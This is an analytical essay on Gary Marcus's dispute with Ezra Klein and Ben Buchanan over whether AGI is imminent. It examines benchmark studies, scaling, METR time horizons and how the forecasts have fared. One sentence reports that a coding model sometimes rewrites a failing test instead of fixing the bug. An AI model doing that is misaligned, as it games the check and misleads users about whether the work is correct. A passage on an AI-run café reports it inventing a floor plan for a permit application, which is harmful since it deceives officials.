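# Gary Marcus's dispute with Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan over whether AGI is imminent

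## What did Klein and Buchanan say, and what did Marcus object to?

On 4 March 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein released a podcast with Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's adviser on AI. Klein told listeners he agreed with the people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. AGI has no settled definition, but it usually means a machine that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in his Substack newsletter that there was almost no chance of AGI arriving that soon.

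Marcus had three complaints, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the other two. He thought Klein was wrong about when AGI would arrive. He also thought Klein had supported that date poorly, because the episode left out the evidence against it. Finally, he thought governments and investors were making expensive choices based on forecasts like Klein's.

### The background in early 2025

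The technology in dispute is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Current AI systems, including ChatGPT, are built around LLMs. Much of their progress has come from scaling, or training new models with more computing power and data. By early 2025, AI companies also had "reasoning" models, LLMs that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had just released Deep Research, a tool that writes an analytical report in minutes. US stocks had fallen in January after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model that seemed to rival American systems while using much less computing power. Donald Trump had returned to office and repealed Biden's executive order on AI.

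That same month, Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* that company leaders were predicting that machines would soon overtake people, while many academic researchers saw the predictions as marketing.

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who has founded AI companies. He thinks AI is possible and desirable and doubts only the current approach to it, according to Bownds's *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (2023), a set of extracts from an earlier interview that Klein did with Marcus. Buchanan worked in the Biden White House for all four years, partly on the National Security Council, and has written three books on AI, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. He was special adviser for AI from June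 2023 to January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025).

### What Klein and Buchanan forecast

Klein opened *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a 2025 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, by saying that for a couple of months, person after person from AI labs and government had been telling him AGI was about to happen. He said they used to think it might take five to fifteen years, but now expected it in two to three, during Trump's second term, because of the products they were releasing and what they were seeing at work. Klein agreed with them, saying "I think they're right."

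Klein also cited a report he had asked Deep Research to write on how the Madisonian constitution copes with polarised national parties. He judged it at least as good as the median report his own research teams could produce in days. People at firms that write a lot of software had also told him that machines would be writing most code by the end of that year or the next.

Buchanan appeared partly as an independent witness, and Klein pointed out that no AI lab was paying him. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* later listed Buchanan as an adviser to Anthropic, one of the leading labs. Nothing in that article suggests that he had the tie in March, so it gives no reason to think Klein misdescribed him. But the tie makes Buchanan a less useful counterexample to the charge that belief in near AGI comes from people with a stake in it.

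Buchanan said that extraordinarily capable AI systems were coming. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit "in the next couple of years", quite likely during Trump's presidency. He knew that some people dismissed this as corporate hype, but said that in the White House, where he had nothing to sell, he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear". He did not say which trend lines, but he probably meant the scaling laws, the regularities linking computing power to AI performance that researchers had worked out by 2020. He traced his conviction to these laws in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

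Klein then asked what the systems would be capable of. Buchanan gave what he called a canonical definition of AGI, "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do", but immediately added that he did not know "that we'll quite see that in the next four years or so". He did expect something like it, a system of remarkable breadth that would exceed human ability in some cases. Klein paraphrased this as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, and Buchanan narrowed it to "key parts of" such jobs.

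This hedge is easy to miss because Klein then said he was "also" pretty convinced, as if Buchanan had just agreed with him, and neither man discussed it further. It matters because Buchanan was willing to use "AGI" loosely for something due within a few years, but doubted that anything would meet the definition before about 2029.

### Three bars, and the dates they imply

The episode put at least three different bars into circulation. Klein's opening covered what people do at a computer. Buchanan's definition covered cognitive tasks in general. Readers of the episode's description met a third wording, in which AGI has to beat humans rather than keep up with them. Counting from 4 March 2025, and taking the end of Trump's term as 20 January 2029, the forecasts come out like this:

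| Forecast | What the system must do | Stated timing | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, in his opening | Basically anything a person does behind a computer, but better than most people | Two to three years | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| The episode's description | Beat humans at almost any cognitive task | "Just a couple of years", in Trump's term | About March 2027, and January 2029 at the latest |
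| Buchanan, on his definition | Almost any cognitive task a human can do | Doubtful in the next four years or so | Probably not before about March 2029 |
| Buchanan, on "something like that" | Great breadth, and key parts of demanding jobs | A couple of years, quite likely in Trump's term | About March 2027 to January 2029 |
| Marcus | Buchanan's definition | "Almost zero chance" in two to three years | Almost certainly not by March 2028 |

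The three standards differ in both scope and required performance, so they don't rank neatly. Klein's is narrower than Buchanan's, since plenty of thinking happens away from a screen, but it requires better-than-average performance, while Buchanan's requires only that the system can do the task. Buchanan's wording also doesn't specify which human he has in mind. The bar is fairly low if he means a typical person, but if he means any person at all, the system has to do things that only a handful of specialists can do, and a machine that outdid most office workers at their desks could still fail. The description's version is the hardest of the three because it combines Buchanan's breadth with a requirement to outperform humans.

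CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview about the episode that a journalism review ran a month later, drops the "almost" and defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed humans at *any* cognitive task. Under that definition, one stubborn weakness is enough to postpone AGI indefinitely. At the other extreme, Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, thought in April 2025 that the newest models might already count as "Jagged AGI", superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. In the same passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Mollick said he could not tell whether the models were AGI proper because of the problems with defining it.

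So some of the disagreement about dates is about what would count as AGI. Buchanan also doubted that AGI, by the only definition Marcus accepted, would come inside Klein's window. But Buchanan was unsure, while Marcus was close to certain, and Buchanan thought that something nearly as important would come anyway. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, summed up Buchanan's view as transformative AI before the end of the decade, which is later and vaguer than what Klein told his listeners.

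Klein also hedged a little. His opening spoke of AGI "or something like it". Three days later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), he posed a hypothetical in which "something we're willing to call AGI" arrives in 2028. He was confident about the forecast but much more cautious about acting on it. When his host, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggested laying off government staff to prepare for AGI, Klein said he would first like to see a bit of what this AI looked like.

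### Marcus's reply

Marcus likes both men and, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, praised much of the episode. He agreed with Klein that AGI will matter enormously when it comes, and that nobody knows what that era will look like. He also liked Buchanan's warning that unchecked AI could encroach on people's rights, his worry about lab employees discussing their techniques at San Francisco house parties, and his argument that safety rules helped the early American railways grow.

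Marcus thought Klein was "dead wrong" about the date, though, because he had learned to discount what the industry says about itself and because current systems still lacked several abilities he had listed as prerequisites in a 2001 book. He saw three possibilities. The missing pieces could all be solved at once, which he compared to a miracle; some could be solved in two or three years while others took longer; or AGI could be impossible. He thought the second was by far the most plausible. He claimed that AGI will come "someday" but named no year.

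Most of the post's force goes into the second complaint, that Klein and Buchanan had assumed near AGI and gone on to discuss policy. Marcus listed what they had left out:

- Press reports had OpenAI's Orion project, the intended GPT-5, running late and disappointing. OpenAI had released it as GPT-4.5 instead, at a high price and to mixed reviews.
- Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the investor Marc Andreessen had made comments that seemed to concede diminishing returns from pure scaling. Nadella had also acknowledged that AI's effect on GDP was minimal so far.
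- Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was fifteen times the size of Grok 2 and had generally disappointed.
- Some reviewers had found Deep Research full of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and even its admirers saw no sign of originality.
- Academic studies kept finding brittle reasoning.
- The industry had a long record of promises it had not kept, driverless cars being the obvious one.

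The transcript confirms Marcus's claim that the episode, which lasts more than an hour, mentions none of these items. The sceptical view gets one sentence, in which Buchanan mentions the charge of corporate hype only to reject it. The closest thing to a technical challenge is a discussion of whether DeepSeek had undermined the case for large amounts of computing power. Marcus's list is also one-sided, and it may not amount to a good argument against AGI by 2028, but people who heard only this episode would not have known about the objections on it.

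Marcus also criticised Mollick, who had commented on Klein's statement on X. As Marcus understood him, Mollick was suggesting that leaders and policymakers were not considering AGI as "a real possibility in the near future". Marcus thought this absurd, because Buchanan, who had been Biden's top AI expert, was saying that AGI could come soon. So were Musk (then close to Trump), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, several *New York Times* journalists and most of the people who fear AI will be catastrophic. Britain and the United States had both set up research centres largely on that premise. In Marcus's view, the possibility being neglected was that AGI is *not* imminent.

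Marcus is right that the idea of imminent AGI gets a hearing. Some of the names he lists are guesses (he only "imagines" that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, agrees), but the list is long enough without them. Still, officials can believe the forecast and do very little to prepare for it. When Klein pressed Buchanan on what the Biden White House had planned for workers who lose their jobs to AI, Buchanan conceded that the work had been more an intellectual exercise than a policy one.

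Marcus's complaint "I miss the old Ezra" is weaker. He correctly recalled that two years earlier Klein had found the output of LLMs "surprisingly hollow" and had compared it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech with no real relationship to the truth. But Bownds records that in the same conversation, when Marcus called ChatGPT the king of pastiche, Klein pushed back by asking whether human beings were not kings of pastiche too. And on 19 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Klein (2023) wrote in *My View on A.I.* that he had come to believe change would soon accelerate to a pace "far faster than is safe for society". Klein already expected rapid change when he doubted that LLMs were truthful, and by 2025 he had added a date to that prediction.

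### Humility about what?

Near the end of his post, Marcus praised Buchanan for gently resisting Klein's "near-dogmatic certainty" about timing, citing Buchanan's remark late in the interview that there should be "an intellectual humility". Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that he had misread the remark, and that Buchanan was more uncertain about what to do than about when AGI would come. Marcus added an update saying that Klein "may well be right", but stood by his broader point about humility.

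The transcript strongly favours Klein's reading. He had been complaining about policy conversations in which somebody announces that the most transformative technology in history is two to three years off, but "things get a little hazy" when he asks what to do about it. Marcus quotes the announcement as Klein's own claim. In context Klein is mimicking the people he talks to, though he had endorsed the same timeline at the start. Buchanan's reply about humility continues, "Before you take a policy action, you have to have some understanding" of what you are doing and why. Marcus's quotation replaces that sentence with an ellipsis. Buchanan went on to say that it is consistent to conclude from the graph that the technology is coming "pretty soon" and still not have a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028, which is closer to agreeing with Klein on timing than to resisting him.

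Marcus's other quotation also reads differently in context. Klein had just asked Buchanan which decisions the Trump administration would face, and Buchanan had named several, such as whether to restrict models that anyone can download and whether to make voluntary safety testing compulsory. When Buchanan declined to say "I know with certainty what the answer is going to be in 2027", he meant the answer to those questions, though on its own the remark sounds like doubt about a forecast.

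Buchanan expressed doubt about when AGI would arrive near the start of the interview, in the sentence after his definition of AGI, not in the passage Marcus chose. Marcus quoted the definition but left out the doubt, which would have supported his argument much better than that passage.

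## How strong were the arguments for and against AGI within three years?

In Klein's episode, he and Buchanan gave three reasons to expect AGI by early 2028: the word of insiders, Klein's Deep Research report and Buchanan's trend lines. Marcus replied that AGI needs four abilities that no existing system reliably has.

### Insiders, a report and a trend

The people who contacted Klein had information he lacked, because lab staff use models before the public does and know how the latest training runs are going. Klein said they had come to him "independent of each other", which makes their agreement sound weightier than it is. People in a handful of labs look at similar results and talk to one another, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten separate observations.

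Klein's contacts also gain if others believe them. Marcus thinks AI companies need imminent AGI to justify their valuations, and that they have fooled many officials who aren't technical experts. This incentive is a good reason to discount the contacts' forecast, but it doesn't explain why the forecast changed. The contacts had a financial stake in AGI when they gave longer timelines too, so something else probably led them to shorten them, unless the labs' growing need for cash did.

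Buchanan's independence mattered to Klein because it removed the financial motive for predicting imminent AGI, but it didn't guarantee that his evidence was separate from the AI companies'. Buchanan said on The Ezra Klein Show that the Defense Department had funded most earlier revolutionary technologies and so understood them, whereas with AI the government lacks that understanding "by default". His view of the frontier probably depended heavily on what the companies published or showed him.

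Klein had at least examined the Deep Research report himself. He pays people to write such reports, so his opinion of its quality carries some weight, and the task is something people do behind a computer, which was his own standard. Still, it was one report, on a subject that scholars have written about for decades, and a system can do well on such a subject by summarising. Klein didn't say whether anyone had checked the report's claims. Colin Fraser, whom Marcus quotes, said that o3, the OpenAI model behind Deep Research, had "failed miserably" whenever he tested it on something verifiable. Unlike Klein, Fraser was trying to make the model fail. Neither his tests nor Klein's single report can establish how often it makes errors in ordinary work.

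Buchanan's trend lines could have been the best evidence of the three, because a steady trend supports a forecast whether or not people trust the forecaster. He may have meant the scaling laws, which show how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers add computing power and data. But they don't establish how low that error must be before a model can do almost any cognitive task. To get a date from them, Buchanan would also have needed to show how prediction error relates to useful abilities and give some reason to think both trends would continue. He did neither on air. The trend is good evidence that systems would keep improving, but it gives little support for any particular year.

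### What Marcus said was missing

Marcus's list comes from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), and he says that nobody has found a principled solution to even one of its four problems since. Each item asks for a *reliable* ability:

- Generalising an abstraction to unfamiliar cases. Someone who has learned long multiplication can apply it to two 20-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before.
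- Reasoning over abstractions. If every red box is locked and this box is red, then it is locked, whatever is inside.
- Keeping track of individuals and their properties without hallucinating. If a story has two doctors and only one is married, a careful reader doesn't marry off the other.
- Understanding complex syntax and meaning. In "the dog that chased the cat was hungry", the dog is the hungry one, even though "the cat was hungry" appears word for word.

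For the first ability, Marcus cited a grid of multiplication results and a study by Apple researchers, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 questions from a popular set of grade-school maths problems into templates, changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each, 5,000 questions in all, and tested 25 models. A system that had learned the method should do as well on the new versions as on the originals. Many small models did noticeably worse, but the best models' scores fell only slightly. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, went from 96% to 92.7%.

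A second test lowered scores far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but did not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. On problems with clauses like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%.

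The first of these results now looks weaker than it did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their drops are not statistically significant under a rival view of which test to use. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. Some of the decline came from harder arithmetic, because the new versions tended to contain larger numbers. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. The irrelevant-clause result is too large to be due to chance, but it needs a human comparison, because a pupil who has learned that every detail in a school problem matters might also subtract the small kiwis.

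The multiplication grid showed o1-mini failing on long numbers, such as 20 digits by 19. It probably came from Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who told the University of Waterloo that o1 struggled beyond nine digits and GPT-4o struggled at four. Deng's argument for the test is good. A student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit numbers, because the method is the same.

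Newer models do better at multiplication. In an informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) gave 67 models seven multiplication problems, five times each. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest problem, which multiplies two nine-digit numbers. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The comparison is imperfect because the May 2025 answer key had a rounding error on the hardest problem. The test also has only seven problems, and none of them comes near 20 digits.

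*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports a much larger test, this time of addition. Models were given 100 pairs of numbers at every length from one digit to 100 and asked for just the answer. They included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Every model got worse as the numbers grew, and most made some errors even at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake explained 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and around nine-tenths of Claude Opus 4.1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The model either lined up the digits wrongly, often because of how it splits numbers into chunks, or carried wrongly when a column added up to exactly 9 or 10.

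The carrying errors look largely like independent slips. If a model has probability *p* of getting each borderline carry wrong, it gets *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, it has an 82% chance of getting 20 borderline carries right. No model could memorise the sums of all pairs of 40-digit numbers, so one that usually gets most of the columns right has learned something like the procedure but carries it out unreliably. This counts against Marcus if he means that models can't generalise at all, but he is still right that they don't do it reliably.

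The way developers train models may also be more to blame than the kind of network. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, small networks with two to twelve layers all scored under 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the failure to the standard method, which doesn't encourage a network to link digits that are far apart, and describes a simple change that helps. The change is specific to this kind of problem, and there is no general fix yet.

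On reasoning over abstractions, Marcus cited work on analogies. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used puzzles such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, which keeps the reasoning the same but makes the puzzle unfamiliar to a model. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% and the three GPT models tested scored between 35% and 49%. A second kind of puzzle used a grid of digits with one missing. GPT-4 scored 81% on the standard version and people scored 72%, but when the gap was in a different place, GPT-4 scored 48% and people scored 77%.

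Those drops are striking, but the models were already outdated when Marcus cited the results in March 2025. The newest system Lewis and Mitchell reported on was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and they deliberately left out reasoning models and prompts that ask a model to work step by step. On the hardest letter puzzles, people scored only 26%, against GPT-4's 20%. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues wrote that AI systems had won medals at international mathematics competitions and helped to prove new results. Proving a new lemma is a clear case of reasoning over abstractions, though a system that can do it won't necessarily reason correctly every time.

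Marcus offered the least evidence for the third ability. He pointed to hallucinations in the latest models, which one measure put at 33%, though he admits the figure varies a lot with context. He also pointed to objects that behave impossibly in videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* later provided some support. Among the models whose scores really did fall, it found several weaknesses, including fragile variable binding, meaning that a model loses track of which value belongs to which thing. But this weakness didn't show up everywhere.

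On syntax, Marcus cited *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025), a preprint he had co-written. The journal version, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, appeared that December. The group gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one list, the model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. When the group asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced strange but grammatical ones.

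This is the weakest of the four studies. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, and they have no human scores for comparison. Some of their "correct" answers are hard to see. "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" is grammatical if Saul is a prize, but many native speakers would reject it. The model also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", a type of sentence linguists call a comparative illusion because it fools people too. For sentences nested inside one another, like the one about the doctor, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons as showing that people and models both struggle with deeper nesting, though people stay above chance.

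Pohl reported for the University of California that the linguist Gašper Beguš and his team asked several versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. Beguš concluded that the most advanced models were "beginning to bridge that gap" between using language and reflecting on it. Murphy and colleagues disagree, saying that o3 fails at the more elementary task of telling structure apart from meaning.

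### Will four old problems all fall in three years?

Marcus argues that AGI needs all four abilities, and that the problems probably won't all be solved in the next three years because they have gone unsolved for 25, despite half a trillion dollars of recent investment. Even if he is right that AGI needs all four, the strength of that inference depends on how the problems are connected.

If each of the four problems has a 40% chance of being solved within three years, and the chances are independent, the chance of solving all four is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%, which is close to Marcus's "almost zero". But if a single advance would solve all four, the chance could approach 40%. It can't exceed 40%, because solving all four can't be more likely than solving any one of them.

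The connection also affects the outcome that Marcus favours, in which some problems get solved soon and others take longer. With independent problems, that outcome has a probability of about 84%. If the four stand or fall together, it has no chance at all: either everything gets solved or nothing does. (The chance of solving nothing rises from 13% to 60%, so this isn't simply good news for Klein.)

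Marcus is poorly placed to insist that his four problems are independent. They look related, since each involves handling variables, rules or structure apart from the particular words or numbers that fill them. He has also long recommended one general remedy, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic. If it worked, it would presumably help with all four. The problems are probably partly independent, but "a miracle" is too strong a term for the possibility that one advance could help with several of them.

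If all we know about something is that it hasn't happened in 25 years, a crude rule gives it a 3 in 28 chance, or 11%, of happening in the next three. If each problem has that chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all is 11% if the solutions come together and a tiny fraction of 1% if they are independent. But the rule treats every year alike, and most of the half trillion dollars came recently. If the next three years bring as much effort as the previous 25, the same rule gives 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that Marcus's track record supports "unlikely" much better than "almost zero".

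Marcus's argument is also looser in its reliance on a *principled* solution, which would explain why a system generalises correctly and guarantee that it always will. On the definition he accepts, AGI needs only a system that can do the tasks, and engineers might build one with unprincipled methods that work well enough.

### Does AGI need to make fewer mistakes than people?

In a footnote, Marcus anticipated the objection that AGI shouldn't have to multiply 20-digit numbers, since people are bad at it. He wrote that "AGI really shouldn't" make such errors, that a system this unreliable at arithmetic will be as unreliable at everything else, and that society shouldn't give it much power. He added that arithmetic interests him because it is a clean test of generalisation. AI companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a good answer is new or a lightly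 edited copy of something in that data.

The last point is strong, and it holds however badly people do arithmetic. Marcus's claim about power is also reasonable, but it concerns when to trust a system, and Buchanan's definition doesn't require AGI to be more reliable than people. Marcus's prediction that systems bad at arithmetic would be bad at everything else has failed, since Bie and colleagues describe systems that help with research mathematics and still get long additions wrong. However, Marcus could cite their conclusion that current models have weaknesses developers can't fully anticipate, and that fixing each one after it is discovered doesn't look like a workable route to reliable general-purpose systems.

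Human reliability would be a fairer standard, but it is more demanding than it sounds, because people often notice their mistakes, check their work or admit that they are stuck. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus argue that the real problem with AI answers to olympiad problems is that models sometimes claim to have solved what they haven't. They would rather a model said "I give up". A system that can't do this falls short of a competent employee even if it makes fewer errors, because somebody else has to find its mistakes.

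### Calculators, code and Claude Code

Most people would use a calculator for a 20-digit multiplication, and models can now do the same. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a few lines of Python to do the addition and stayed far more accurate than the models working unaided. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's answer.

The most contested part of the argument is whether this helps or hurts Marcus. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Marcus counts such combinations as neurosymbolic AI, because exact, rule-following code does what the neural network can't do reliably. In April 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the biggest advance in AI since the LLM. The tool's source code had leaked, and one function drew attention because it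 wrapped the model in 3,167 lines of hand-specified logic with 486 branch points.

Many readers who commented under Marcus's post disagreed. Several said that a harness is just normal software engineering. One pointed out that, on so broad a definition, checking a password when someone logs in to ChatGPT would make it neurosymbolic, so LLM products would have qualified from the start. Another called Claude Code a front end that organises calls to the model, and said the model is still "the brains of the operation". Some suspected Marcus of stretching the term so he could claim the success of a technology he had spent years doubting.

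Marcus replied that he had been saying for 25 years that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was not enough, and "getting hammered for it". He also said that Claude Code was far from perfect and only one step of many. He has a point about consistency, since in an earlier post, *Math is hard*, he compared language models unfavourably with a pocket calculator but allowed that some kind of hybrid might well work. One of the critics agreed that the recent gains in coding tools come from the deterministic software around the model, but denied that this should be called neurosymbolic.

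Developers added code around LLMs because the model alone wasn't dependable, which supports Marcus if he claimed only that a bigger LLM won't become AGI on its own. But it doesn't support his claim about when AGI will arrive. Buchanan's definition refers to a *system*, so a model with a calculator is as eligible as a model without one. And if ordinary software around an LLM counts as the missing ingredient, the companies Marcus accused of following the wrong path were already adding it, so the need for a new kind of AI is no longer a reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

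It is still unclear how many problems tools can solve. Models can use code for arithmetic because there is an exact procedure to run, but there is no comparable procedure for determining whether a source supports a sentence or which of two doctors is married. Even in programming, where a harness can run tests automatically, one commenter complained that a model asked to deal with a failing test sometimes rewrites the test instead of fixing the bug. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts, contrary to Marcus, that models with a richer picture of the world will need explicit symbolic reasoning less for their own computations, and that people will need it more for dealing with those models. If that is right, harnesses are a temporary support for models that are still too weak, but if Marcus is right, harnesses will have to do much more of the work.

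## How have the forecasts fared since March 2025?

Klein's forecast is for March 2027 to March 2028, so as of December 2026 it can't have failed. Marcus's could have failed if AGI had arrived early, and in September 2026 two prominent executives announced that it had. The people who run the test on which they based the claim would not say that AGI had arrived.

### Did bigger models stop paying off?

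Marcus argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (February 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the disappointments he later accused Klein of ignoring, support a modest version of that claim. The companies that built them had made their models much larger and got less than they hoped for.

But AI progress as a whole wasn't slowing. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The method behind those models was already working when Marcus wrote his reply to Klein, though another way of improving models was disappointing people.

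OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many users. That October, Marcus wrote in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* that the model "came late and fell short", and that anyone who thought the current approach was close to AGI was "delusional". He also cited Apple's research on reasoning models, AI pioneer Rich Sutton's agreement, and programmer Andrej Karpathy's view that AGI was a decade away.

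Critics replied that GPT-5 was on trend, and Wiblin agrees. The jump from GPT-4 was large, but OpenAI had released several models in between, so people compared GPT-5 with something only a few months old. GPT-5 was also probably smaller than GPT-4.5, which makes it a poor test of whether making models larger improves them. Marcus reasonably answered that if a company with OpenAI's money had stopped making its models bigger, that suggested scaling was no longer worth the cost.

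His October verdict held up poorly in other ways. Karpathy had recently dismissed coding agents as slop, but two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He was talking about programming, not the date of AGI. Wiblin credits the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and says the only explanation he has heard for it is more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, such as getting models to keep learning after training.

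Making models larger also started to produce gains again. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, which Wiblin believes was the biggest model anyone had trained. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it made about six months' worth of progress in three months. Progress returned to the earlier rate over the next two months. That looks like a one-off gain from size, but Marcus's account of 2025 gave little reason to expect it.

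Klein also passed on a prediction that machines would write most code, and its date has now passed. According to Wiblin, Anthropic was reporting by mid-2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged. So the prediction came true at one leading lab, though that doesn't show it came true at ordinary companies.

### From one hour to 27

The most cited trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. Its standard method assumes that each doubling in a task's length cuts a model's odds of success by the same factor. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

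In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held until March 2028, when Klein's window ends, the horizon would be nearly 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. METR needed harder tasks because the best models had reached the top of its scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. An earlier revision of the tasks, in January 2026, suggests how much the choice of tasks matters. METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 109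 days since 2024 on the old tasks, but every 89 days on the revised set.

Outside analysts have found the growth rate of METR's time horizons more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

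A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend look less impressive, but most of the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

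A bigger problem with using the trend to predict when AGI will arrive is that succeeding half the time isn't enough to replace an employee. Repeated attempts only partly help. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. METR also compares models with people who are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might be much faster.

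Companies' own data suggest a large gap between benchmark-based estimates and performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's headline figure. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios apply to extrapolations, not to METR's direct measurements, but they are a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as equivalent to three days of someone's actual job.

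### Work without an answer key

Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. This is harder with business strategy, where results may take a year to appear. Models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November tests that required judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

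The results depend heavily on how much of a job the test includes. Wiblin reports that on GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders were AI systems. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of messy office work, Fable fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The mistakes are better evidence than the losses, because many new cafés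 run by people fail too, but a competent manager wouldn't make many mistakes like these.

These systems are improving, and Wiblin thinks they have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody has a good way to measure whether they are improving faster at messy work than at tidy work, so it is very hard to say when they will be able to do almost any cognitive task.

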